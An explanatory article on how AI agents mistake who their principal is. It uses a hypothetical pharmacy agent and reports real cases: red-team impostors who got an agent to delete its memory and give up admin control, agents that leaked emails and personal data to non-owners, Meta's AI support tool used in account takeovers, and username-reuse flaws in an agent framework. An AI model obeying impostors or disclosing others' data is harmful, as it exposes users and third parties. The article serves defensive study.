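# How AI agents should establish whom they are serving

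## What is an agent's principal, and how can an agent mistake one person for another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to do things for somebody, such as sending messages, looking up records, placing orders and changing settings. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and authority it acts. The agent seldom has a direct way to tell who that is. It receives a message and an identifier, such as a phone number, an email address or an account name. Software then has to match the identifier to the right person, and sometimes it picks the wrong one, so the agent works for a stranger.

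The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when a principal "manifests assent" to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Software fits this definition badly because it is hard to say what its consent would be, and *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) notes that the legal definition does not necessarily cover everything that people in commerce call an agent. The principal's assent still matters for software, however. Someone who receives a patient's old phone number never appointed the patient's agent, and the patient never agreed that it should take that person's orders.

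Writers on AI use the term "principal" more loosely than the law does. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes a principal as the person, organisation or authorised role that an agent acts for and answers to, under a mandate that the principal can revoke. The owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down, may be someone else. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three types of principal, namely Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. An agent can use this rule to decide whose instructions carry weight in a chat, but not to tell whether the person typing as the user is the account holder.

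Computer security uses "principal" in an older and narrower sense. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations. That entity is usually an account, and the tutorial's glossary uses the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals may use. A system can serve this kind of principal correctly while the wrong person is using the account. That is the confusion that matters for agents, so "principal" is best kept for the person or organisation.

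### A pharmacy that knows its patients by phone number

A pharmacy chain might use an agent that texts patients and recognises them by phone number. It sends refill reminders, discusses prescriptions and changes the delivery address when a patient asks. One patient, Ruth Dolan, takes a drug for epilepsy. Several separate conditions must be met before the agent should text her about it, most of which people usually lump together as "knowing who she is".

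| Term | Meaning | The question at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A value that picks out a person or an account | Which number did this text come from? |
| Binding | The link a system holds between an identifier and a particular principal | Whose number does the pharmacy take it to be? |
| Authentication | Checking that whoever is present controls a credential, such as a password or a device, that belongs to an account | Can the person texting now unlock Dolan's account? |
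| Identity proofing | Checking that an account belongs to a particular real person | Did anyone ever establish that the account is this Ruth Dolan's, for instance from her driving licence? |
| Authorisation | Deciding what someone may do | May the account holder send this drug to a new address? |
| Delegation | A principal's grant of limited authority to an agent, in a form that others can check | Did Dolan let the agent deal with her insurer, and can the insurer see that she did? |

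A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the next. People most often read too much into authentication. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a process in which someone proves control of an account's authenticators to show that they are the subscriber "associated with that account". This proof only connects the person to the account, so Dolan's nephew will pass if he has her phone and passcode.

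Whether the account represents the real Ruth Dolan depends on what happened at enrolment. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a provider first distinguishes the applicant from other people, then validates the documents and details they supplied, and then opens an account and registers authenticators to it. Someone who opens an account with only a phone number goes through none of these checks. And a pharmacist who inspected Dolan's passport three years ago can't tell from that check who is holding her phone tonight.

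Confirming someone's identity doesn't establish what they are authorised to do. Dolan's daughter may be who she says she is and still have no right to discuss her mother's prescriptions. If Dolan wants her daughter or the agent to act for her, she has to delegate that authority, and some login systems issue tokens that can record the delegation.

The simplest term in the table, "identifier", also causes trouble, because NIST's definition requires that an identifier is "never assigned to any other entity within that context". Phone companies give old numbers to new customers, so a phone number doesn't meet this condition. By NIST's definition, the pharmacy has no identifier for Dolan, only a phone number that was hers when somebody wrote it down.

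### The chain from a message to a person

When an agent answers a text as Dolan's, it assumes that the message came from the channel it appears to come from, that the channel belongs to the account, that the account leads to the right stored record (with its name, prescriptions and address), and that the record describes the person who is actually texting. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the other three are true.

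Suppose a prankster forges the sender's number on a text. The number, the account and the record are all Dolan's, but the message did not come from her phone. The general rule is that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority" (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). It comes from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents and trying to break them in a live laboratory.

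The text may also be genuine, but sent by the new holder of a number that used to be Dolan's. The error is then in the link between the channel and the account. Forgery checks won't catch it, because nobody has forged anything.

Software that patients never see usually links their accounts to their records. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a memory store shared by several agents, with a central component that decides which memories each agent may read. In 450 trials with every memory set to private, no agent retrieved another agent's memories. But the paper notes that the component applies its rule to whatever user identity it receives, without verifying it. If an earlier step identifies the wrong user, for instance because a rogue agent has registered itself as that user's latest session, the rule would "faithfully enforce access control for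 the wrong partition". A system could therefore score perfectly on access control and still open the wrong patient's file every time. The researchers had not tested whether an attacker could cause such a misidentification.

The phone number, the account and the record may all be Dolan's while her husband types the reply. Households share phones, and an agent that sees only text has little evidence of who is typing.

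Agents also add links of their own. The pharmacy's agent might query Dolan's insurer through a gateway, which passes the request to another system. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, points out that two machines can authenticate the channel between them while systems further along cannot see who made the original request. The insurer can verify that it is talking to the gateway without knowing whether Dolan is behind the request.

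A broken link is also hard to find afterwards without the right records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes organisations that have identified the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable principal. In some cases several principals share one service account, and in others an agent serves many people and the logs do not show who each task was for. A pharmacy in that position could see that its agent changed an address on Tuesday, but not who asked for the change.

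### Three ways to end up with the wrong person

The chain shows where a mistake can occur, but how to prevent it depends largely on what caused it.

Sometimes nobody has checked the binding between a person and a phone number or email address. Dolan reads out her number at the counter and the clerk types a 7 for a 1. The pharmacy doesn't confirm the number by sending it a code, so every refill reminder, with the name of the drug in it, goes to a stranger. Something similar happened at Meta in 2026, when an AI support tool sent Instagram password-reset links to email addresses that had no connection with the accounts, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*.

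A stale binding was correct when somebody made it but no longer is. Suppose the clerk typed the number correctly and Dolan confirmed it with a code. Two years later she changes her number, and the old one goes to a man across town. The pharmacy's file still lists it as verified. The agent texts him that an order is on its way, he asks when it will come, and the agent gives him her delivery slot and the name of her drug. There is no attacker, and everyone has behaved reasonably. Permissions can become stale in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some agents outlive the user session that authorised them, and recommends that organisations decide in advance whether such an agent's credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation.

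The remaining failure is a false match, in which the agent attaches the person to someone else's record. Dolan texts from her new number, which the pharmacy has never seen, and gives her name and date of birth. The agent finds the record of another Ruth Dolan with the same date of birth, who lives two hundred miles away, and discusses that woman's blood thinner. If it also saves the new number to that record, the number stays linked to the wrong patient. The opposite error, a missed match, would leave Dolan with two incomplete records, so nobody may notice if she is prescribed two drugs that should not be taken together. NIST describes identity resolution as distinguishing one individual within the population that a provider serves, so the amount of detail needed to avoid a false match depends on the size of that population. A name and date of birth may be enough for a village pharmacy but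 not for a national chain.

These failures need different remedies. A confirmation code at enrolment catches the clerk's typing error, but not the stale number, which passed that test two years earlier. It doesn't catch the false match either. Dolan controls the phone she is texting from, so she would return the correct code and the agent would still have the wrong file open.

Mistaking one person for another is different from misunderstanding what the right person wants. If Dolan texts "stop these", meaning the reminders, and the agent cancels her repeat prescription, it has identified its principal correctly but misunderstood her request. Most guidance on helpful behaviour is about such misunderstandings. Anthropic's document says Claude should attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, all of which presupposes that Claude has identified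 the right principal.

A clarifying question can repair a misunderstanding, since Dolan will explain that she only meant the reminders. But if the agent has mistaken the man with her old number for Dolan, he will answer the same question clearly and sincerely, and he is still the wrong person. Getting better at reading requests does not fix this mistake, and may only help the agent serve the stranger better. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents have no "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they merely talk to and what they owe to each. They found that in practice agents default to satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

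### Why the mistake costs more when an agent makes it

An agent that mistakes one person for another keeps acting on the mistake without anyone directing it. Businesses made similar mistakes before they used agents, but their systems did less on their own. A mailing list with a bad address sends a leaflet to the wrong house, and a login page that admits the wrong person leaves that person to do any damage by hand.

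Agents often act when nobody is watching. Anthropic's document says that operators who deploy Claude to talk to the public often aren't monitoring the conversation in real time. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. It also lets the agent run scheduled jobs and rewrite its own instruction files. In practice, the scheduled jobs frequently failed to run, and people still initiated most of what the agents did. But a reminder service is about as simple as scheduled work gets, and a pharmacy would have little use for one that a person had to start each time.

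An agent also remembers, so a mistake about a person can outlast the conversation in which it happened. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested what happens when one user's login details turn up in the memory of an agent that is serving another. The tests ran in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When the users' logins were simply mixed in one store, another user's credential came up for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, but the agents rarely acted on it. A harder test, which involved no attacker, replaced the user's own credential for one app with someone else's valid credential, left out the owner's name, and put it under a heading that presented it as the user's. All seven agents used the wrong credential, in 80% to 94% of runs depending on the model, and in up to 43% of runs they changed the other user's account.

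So and colleagues designed that test to be dangerous, and it doesn't estimate how often such mix-ups occur in real deployments. It does show that little prevents misuse once an agent has the wrong details. After logging in to a stranger's account, one model looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and another in 5 of 116. In one run, an agent bought the earbuds its user had asked for with another person's saved card and passed all nine of the task's automatic tests. Writing the owner's name before or inside each credential line cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. When the researchers wrote the wrong owner's name, much of the misuse came back. The remedy therefore depends on the system knowing whose credential it is when it makes the note, and at the pharmacy a stale number or a false match makes the system get that wrong.

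An agent that can change contact details can make its own mistake about someone's identity harder to detect. The pharmacy's agent can edit delivery addresses, and it would be natural to let it update phone numbers and emails too. The pharmacy uses these details to recognise its patients. Suppose the man who now has Dolan's old number is also a customer, and he asks the agent to send his order to his own address and add his email. The agent mistakenly writes both into Dolan's file. He would then pass the checks that should expose the error, because codes sent to the phone or email would reach him and the address on file would be his. When Dolan calls to ask where her tablets are, her details won't match the file.

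## How have AI agents taken the wrong person for their principal?

In nearly every documented case, someone impersonated the principal. A researcher or a thief claimed someone else's name, address or account, and the agent, or the software around it, accepted the claim. Accidental mix-ups, like the one with the man who now has Ruth Dolan's old number, rarely appear in the public record.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, which Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. It kept its memory in files and could run any command on the machine. Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else who wrote to it was a "non-owner", and many of the tests were meant to find out what a non-owner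 could get from an agent.

The study does not show how often agents mistake one person for another. The researchers looked for counterexamples, reasoning that one successful attack proves a weakness exists, whereas proving a system robust takes much more evidence. They also did not report every failed attempt. Several of them tried to pass as an agent's owner and failed before somebody found a method that worked, so a success rate would be meaningless. The models also date from early 2026, with four of the agents running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

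### An impostor whom the agent caught once

An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users, until Ash stopped cooperating and replied that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the user ID, and Ash refused after noticing that the two didn't match.

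The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or its own warnings about this person. It inferred that it was talking to its owner from only the display name and the tone of the messages. It went along with an instruction to shut down its system, and it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The impostor was able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access to it, so the real Chris no longer controlled Ash.

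Ash's earlier refusal was a weak defence because it relied on tracking user IDs within one channel, where Ash could see that the new "Chris" was the person it had just turned away. The private channel presumably showed the same ID, but Ash had nothing to compare it with, because its standing instructions did not include the real Chris's ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to those instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. They point out that this works for Discord but is much harder for an agent that works across many services, some of which may offer no stable ID. A pharmacy that texts its patients has the same problem, because it has only phone numbers to identify them.

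The method worked again after the two weeks were over. A researcher posing as Chris falsely told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was threatening to harm him, and asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people too, and within minutes members of the laboratory wrote to ask about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension. If Harasha had been a real person, the mistake would have harmed him, a third party, the most.

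Even a stable ID helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. Another agent, Flux, saw its Discord messages labelled with its own user ID and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to clear up the confusion.

### Agents that served people who made no claim to own them

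The researchers often got the agents, Doug and Mira, to comply without impersonating anybody. Non-owners asked them to run commands, list and move files, and hand over the files' contents. The agents did most of what was asked, even for people outside the laboratory whom their owner, Andy, had never mentioned. They tended to refuse only requests that looked openly suspicious, and whether a task helped Andy didn't seem to matter.

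Ash gave away more to a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher told it a story about lost emails, rejected each of its suggestions, and then accused it of violating privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher said that time was running out and asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash produced a file of 124 records, each with the sender's address, the subject line and an internal message number. Most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text as well, Ash supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails.

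In a similar test, researchers put an invented owner's private details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in one of the emails, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank account details and medical information.

These agents failed at authorisation; they had not mistaken the researcher for their owner. Ash could have known exactly who was asking and still have handed over the 124 records. Recognising a stranger helps an agent only if it has a rule about what strangers may have.

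The agents did occasionally act loyally. When a non-owner asked the agent Doug to set up a meeting with Andy, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, then sent an email justifying its refusal. In the process, it revealed Andy's private email address.

### A refusal that would have shut out the real owner

Doug and Mira did better against an outright impostor. A researcher emailed both of them from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said a thief had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and told them to ignore the "fake Andy" until he recovered the accounts. Both agents refused and called the message social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

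The agents were right, but Shapira and colleagues found their reasoning circular. The agents asked for confirmation on Discord and got a reply from Andy's account saying he was still himself. A thief who controlled the account would have said the same. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

The researcher offered to prove himself with a photograph or by answering questions. Doug turned this down because the claimant controlled those methods, and accepting them would let him decide "what counts as proof". That is sound reasoning, and it would also have left the real Andy with no way back in if the story had been true. (Doug and Mira ran on Claude and Ash on Kimi, but they faced different tricks, so these cases say little about which model is harder to fool.)

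### How thieves got into Instagram accounts through the help desk

Companies set up account recovery for genuine owners who can no longer prove ownership in the usual way, the people Doug and Mira would have turned away. Meta gave part of this job to an AI support assistant in December 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it was extending the assistant, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. This is the assistant that sent reset links to email addresses unconnected to the accounts.

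Meta's fullest explanation is in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter that one of its lawyers sent to the attorney general of Nebraska on 5 June. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link. The system should have compared the address they gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed, but it failed to do so and sent the link to the address given. Whoever opened the link could set a new password, and could then log in unless the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for further proof such as a code sent to a phone.

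Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach from 17 April, but people on Telegram had reportedly been discussing the weakness since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). By the end of May the instructions were circulating widely. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The hackers also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

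The Maine register lists 20,225 people affected, a figure better read as a maximum than a minimum. Meta counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had "likely" entered. In its letter, Meta calls Nebraska's share of 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have been recovering their own accounts, and SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total. Some reports nevertheless treated the total as a minimum, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), which uses the words "at least".

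Meta would have trouble telling account owners from thieves, because an owner who has lost an old mailbox and asks for the link at a new address makes much the same request as a thief.

### Was it the chatbot or the code behind it?

Reporters and Meta described this incident differently. Reporters said hackers persuaded a chatbot to hand over accounts. In a video described by Krebs on Security, an attacker first appears to connect from near the account holder's home, then tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends that address a code that allows a password reset. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, said chatbots are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff.

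Meta, by contrast, said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path", which failed to check the address.

The two versions are mostly compatible. "Persuasion" overstates what the attackers did. In the message that 404 Media quoted from the video, the attacker simply asks the assistant to link a new email address and promises to send back the code, with no argument or cover story that a more sceptical chatbot might have seen through. The assistant passed the request on, and software further down the line should have stopped it, since ordinary code can reliably compare two email addresses without a language model's judgment.

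Still, if the tool worked as intended, as Meta says, then Meta intended an assistant that could start a password reset on a stranger's word, with only a later check to protect the account. Meta has logs that the reporters lacked, but it also has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug. In its letter, Meta describes reset links sent to the wrong address but does not mention the step in the hackers' video where the assistant adds a new address to the account. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, which fits its diagnosis but is hardly independent evidence for it.

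Engadget reported that the assistant seemed to check a person's identity by where they were connecting from, and quoted Meta's December announcement that its systems were getting better at recognising familiar devices and locations. Location is poor evidence of identity because neighbours share it and the attackers could fake it.

Early reports also disagreed about whether the attack could bypass two-factor authentication. MacRumors (2026) wrote on 1 June that it appeared to have done so in some cases. Quartz (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, stated outright that it could, and CPO Magazine cited victims who believed the same. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video told their followers that the method failed on every account with two-factor authentication. Hackers have little reason to understate what they can do, and Meta's letter supports their account. On 10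 June Engadget corrected its own article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them. Some victims may have mistaken these resets for break-ins. Although the recovery tool sent the link to the wrong mailbox, the second factor seems on balance to have held, since the attacker still didn't have the owner's phone.

Some owners who lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human, so they had to seek help from the same automated support that had let the thief in.

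### Customer-service agents that believed the sender's address

Some customer-service agents appear to have had hardly any rule for identifying customers, whereas Meta's tool had a rule about email addresses that the software failed to apply. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research that earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some of the agents identified a customer by the sender's address displayed on an email, which a stranger can forge, and then acted on that customer's account. Depending on the systems the company had connected it to, such an agent might change a profile, read out billing statements or transfer money.

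Other systems verified the sender and still picked the wrong customer. A message can carry more than one address, and in these systems the mail software checked one, which belonged to the attacker, while the agent looked up the account under another. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also found a way to make a victim's own mailbox send a message containing the attacker's instruction. No check of the sender can catch this, because the message really did come from the customer's account.

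The same research covers automated phone lines, which many companies run alongside their chat agents. Some of these lines accept a caller whose number matches the one on the account, although callers can forge that too. Others ask for a fact the customer should know, and in one case the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number. An attacker can therefore take over an account by phone even if the company's chat agent is careful.

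The payments suggest that companies accepted the flaws as real. They don't show how common such flaws are, because bounty hunters look for systems that break. The weakness also exists outside shops and airlines. IntelliBrain (2026) describes how ServiceNow, whose software runs many companies' internal help desks, linked outside users to accounts on its agent platform using only their email addresses.

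### Usernames that can change hands

OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and the others, lets an owner set an allowlist of people who may give the agent orders. Ash's model made the error with the false Chris, but with an allowlist, ordinary code could make the same error before the model reads the message.

According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), the most common pattern among the flaws in OpenClaw's links to chat services was identifying people by a name they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every user has a permanent ID and a display name, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so anyone who renamed themselves "alice" received Alice's access. The code listed a name match as one of the permitted kinds, and the paper concludes that the developers knowingly accepted display names as a convenience.

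The Telegram version of this flaw comes closest to a stale binding. Each Telegram account has a permanent number. Its holder can also choose a username, and if they later give it up, somebody else can take it. OpenClaw accepted usernames on its Telegram allowlist, so an operator could accidentally let in a stranger who had taken over a listed username, according to *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames*, an entry in OSV, a public catalogue of software flaws.

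*CVE-2026-28480 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how attackers could exploit the flaw by deliberately obtaining recycled usernames. The code treated anyone who took a recycled username the same way, including someone who simply liked the name.

There is no sign that anyone exploited this vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 9 March, in an assessment included in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026). OpenClaw's developers fixed the vulnerability in version 2026.2.14 by accepting only Telegram's permanent numeric IDs, and added a warning for operators whose old lists still contained usernames.

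VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* relays a later analysis that found the same mistake in the code for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams, which the Telegram repair had not fixed. Some of this code compared permanent IDs while the agent was running, but it obtained those IDs at start-up by looking up the names on the list of trusted people. Anyone who had the right name at that moment could get their own permanent ID onto the list, and every later check would accept them as the trusted person. Replacing names with stable IDs is good advice, but each ID still has to belong to the right person when it is first recorded.

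### Why the record contains so few innocent mistakes

None of these cases involves an agent reaching a stranger because a phone number or email address now belonged to someone else. The Telegram flaw could have led to something similar, but CISA knew of no instance of this. The test in which agents used another person's login details involved no attacker, but researchers had created the mix-up.

Stale bindings may mislead agents more often than reported cases suggest, because these errors are harder to notice than impersonation. Hackers publish videos of impersonation, companies pay rewards for reports of it, and people notice when the Obama White House account starts posting pro-Iranian images. But when a reminder goes to Dolan's old phone number, the man who now has that number deletes a text about somebody else's tablets, the pharmacy's system records a successful delivery, and Dolan supposes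 that the reminders have stopped. Unless one of them complains, the error goes undocumented.

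## What happens when a phone number passes to someone else?

Phone companies routinely give old numbers to new customers, and the earlier holder's reminders, login codes and online accounts often come with them. The man who now has Ruth Dolan's number could have got it simply by signing up for a phone. Stale bindings like this rarely appear in reports about AI agents, but researchers have studied them in phone numbers for years.

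### Why phone companies reuse numbers

The supply of phone numbers is finite. A North American number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1, which leaves 6.4 billion combinations for 20 countries. Companies receive numbers in local blocks of a thousand or ten thousand, so many sit idle where nobody needs them. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) points out that adding an eleventh digit would be hugely expensive because many automated devices can handle only ten. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, therefore pushes companies to reissue old numbers before they open new blocks. In a proposal to curb robocalls, the FCC (2026) calls numbers a "limited public resource" that belongs neither to the phone companies nor to the people who use them.

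US companies must keep a disconnected number out of use for at least 45 days. They can hold it for up to 90 days if it belonged to a private customer and up to 365 days if it belonged to a business. In Britain the wait depends on the operator. Giffgaff holds numbers for a year and Three for at least 18 months, according to *Phone number recycling investigation* by Which?, a British consumer organisation.

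The often-repeated figure that Americans give up 35 million phone numbers a year is out of date. American Banker's *Old phone numbers are ticking time bombs for customers' accounts* traces it to FCC data from 2013 to 2016. Lee and Narayanan compare it with the about 860 million numbers in use at the end of 2018.

At the end of 2024, companies had assigned 1,038 million numbers to customers and were holding 72.3 million in the waiting period, according to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026). Companies may hold a number in that period for no more than a year. If they followed that rule, customers must have given up at least 72 million numbers during 2024, twice the usual figure. Mobile companies held 29.1 million of the waiting numbers. If nearly all of those came from private customers, whose numbers can be held for only 90 days, the yearly total for mobile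 numbers alone would be closer to 120 million.

Many of these numbers never belonged to anyone like Dolan, though. Some robocallers use and discard millions of numbers to avoid spam filters. The FCC's robocall proposal cites a court complaint about one operation that used 474.8 million numbers in under two years, 72% of them for a single call. The official counts combine such numbers with ones that people had used for years, so they don't show how often a patient's number passes to a stranger.

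### What a new holder can find on an old number

Lee and Narayanan tested what somebody could learn about a phone number's earlier holders before taking the number. In 2020 they opened a prepaid account at each of the two largest US carriers, Verizon and T-Mobile, and used the online forms where customers choose a new number. The forms showed the available numbers in full, so the researchers could look them up.

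The researchers identified previously used numbers by their spacing. A new block has long runs of available numbers, while an old block has available numbers scattered among those in use. They kept only blocks in which no two available numbers were within ten of each other. This gave them 159 numbers at Verizon and 1,438 at T-Mobile, from which they drew 100 at random.

They then checked the 259 numbers for traces of earlier holders, as a thief might. They typed each number into the account-recovery pages of Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal and Yahoo, and stopped as soon as they learned whether an account existed. They also searched for the numbers on two people-search services, which sell personal details, and checked any email addresses they found against a public index of data breaches.

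| What the researchers found | Numbers (of 259) | What a new holder might do |
|---|---|---|
| An entry on a people-search service | 171 | Learn the earlier holder's name and details, and pose as that person |
| An account at one or more of the six websites | 171 | Reset the password with a code sent by text |
| An account of this kind, and an email address caught up in a password breach | 100 | Buy the leaked password and receive the login code by text |
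| At least one of these | 215 | Carry out at least one of the three attacks |

The two groups each contain 171 numbers by coincidence, and they overlap only partly. The results don't show how many accounts a thief could have entered. Some owners may have turned off recovery by text or changed a leaked password, and the researchers, for good reason, did not try to find out. They were confident about 68 numbers linked to Yahoo or AOL accounts, because those sites accepted a text both for resetting the password and for the second login check, and offered users no safer option.

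The study covered two carriers, and the researchers deliberately picked blocks likely to contain used numbers, so its figure of 215 out of 259, or 83%, doesn't give the odds for an ordinary new number. They estimated separately that a Verizon prepaid customer who chose a block at random would get a used number about 42% of the time, with a margin of error from 31% to 53%. That estimate assumes that every number in the newer-looking blocks is unused. But when the researchers looked up 259 numbers from those newer-looking blocks, 97 had entries on the people-search services, so 42% is probably too low.

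Used numbers also went to new holders quickly. In a sample of Verizon's blocks, 86.5% of the numbers available in September 2020 were no longer available by the end of October, and the researchers calculated that a number stays available for about 1.2 months. Including the waiting period, Dolan's old number would typically reach somebody else three or four months after she gave it up.

She would have had trouble finding out how long she had before the carrier reassigned her number. Lee and Narayanan called customer service at T-Mobile and Verizon 13 times each to ask about the waiting period. They got seven different answers from T-Mobile, ranging from an hour to a year, and eight from Verizon. Both carriers have since published the waiting period and now remind customers to update their accounts.

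The wait can also help someone who wants a particular person's number. Lee and Narayanan describe an abuser who learns that a former partner has changed numbers, waits until the old one becomes available and takes it. The abuser could then break into the partner's accounts, or text friends as the partner and ask for the new number. An agent at the partner's pharmacy might give her new address to anyone who asked from the old number. People who fear this can "park" the old number by moving it to a cheap service that keeps it in their name, but they have to do so before they give it up.

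### The messages that keep coming

A new holder may learn about the previous one without trying. To measure this, Lee and Narayanan acquired 200 used numbers, 20 at a time, and kept each for a week between November 2020 and January 2021. They recorded who called or texted and when, but did not look at the messages, to protect the earlier holders' privacy.

Nineteen of the numbers, nearly 10%, received something sensitive. Six got login codes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. Fourteen got calls or texts of a kind likely to reveal personal details, including pharmacy calls, hospital calls, school alerts and banking texts. (One number got both.)

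The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers took only numbers that still had an online account attached, so 10% is probably too high for used numbers in general. But they could count only senders whose business they could identify, and in a single week, a pharmacy that sends one reminder a month would have had only about a one in four chance of showing up.

Lee and Narayanan warn that a new holder might be able to change appointments or prescriptions by replying. How much damage a reply can do depends on what the system receiving it can do. If an automated call only asks the patient to press 1 to confirm a refill, the wrong person can do no more than confirm it. Dolan's pharmacy has an agent that can answer questions about her medicines and change her delivery address, so the wrong person can use an ordinary text to find out about her medicines or redirect her deliveries.

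People who get a recycled phone number often run into problems with it. In *The Annoying, the Disturbing, and the Weird*, McDonald, Sugatan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 195 people about using phone numbers as identifiers. According to Lee and Narayanan, 72 of them (37%) reported bad experiences with recycled numbers. Some received calls and texts meant for an earlier holder, and others couldn't add their number to an online service because someone else's account was already using it.

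The second problem could become more serious at the pharmacy. If the man with Dolan's old number tries to register as a patient, a strict system will reject the number as already taken. A more accommodating agent might recognise the number, mistake him for Dolan and open her file.

### How many people leave an old number on file?

In a Which? survey of more than 15,000 of its members, 7% reported trouble after a company deactivated or reassigned a phone number. This is far below the 37% that McDonald and colleagues found, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The Which? figure covers landlines as well as mobiles, and includes people who lost their own number because they rarely used it. Which? members are also not a random sample of the British public.

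Their answers about updating records are more useful for judging the risk of a stale binding. One in ten had changed their mobile number in the past decade. Of these, only half said they had given the new number to every relevant company and organisation, a quarter had updated some of their accounts, and one in ten had updated none. So out of every thousand members, about a hundred had changed their number and at least 35 had left the old one on file somewhere. An old number is easy to leave on file because people have so many accounts. Lee and Narayanan cite a 2017 estimate that the average user has 150 online accounts.

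The Which? investigation began when one of its journalists forgot a Facebook password and entered their mobile number to reset it. Facebook offered two profiles, one of which belonged to the woman who previously had the number. A reset code for her account would have gone to the journalist's phone. The journalist warned her instead, but getting that far had required no technical skill or bad intentions.

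Checking whether a phone number still works probably wouldn't help businesses much in spotting numbers that have changed hands. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) looked up 488 million phone numbers from a leak of Facebook data and found that 58% had WhatsApp accounts more than six years after the data was collected. The researchers count these numbers as still active, and note that people can keep a number for years by moving it between phone companies. But some of the accounts may belong to new holders, and the other 42% of numbers must include some whose holders kept them but don't use WhatsApp.

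### What a list of disconnected numbers can show

The United States has a Reassigned Numbers Database, which the FCC ordered in 2018 and opened in 2021, mainly to reduce automated calls to the wrong people. It records the latest date on which a company permanently disconnected each number. Phone companies must report these dates, but callers choose whether to check the database, according to the FCC's *Information Collection Being Submitted for Review and Approval* (2026).

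Under rules published by the FCC (2019), the caller enters a phone number and a past date, and the database returns "yes", "no" or "no data". "Yes" means that the phone company disconnected the number on or after that date (FCC, 2021). "No" means that it did not, and "no data" means that the database lacks the information to tell, according to *Yes, No or No Data* by ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association. The records go back only to 27 January 2021, so they will not show that somebody gave up a number in 2020.

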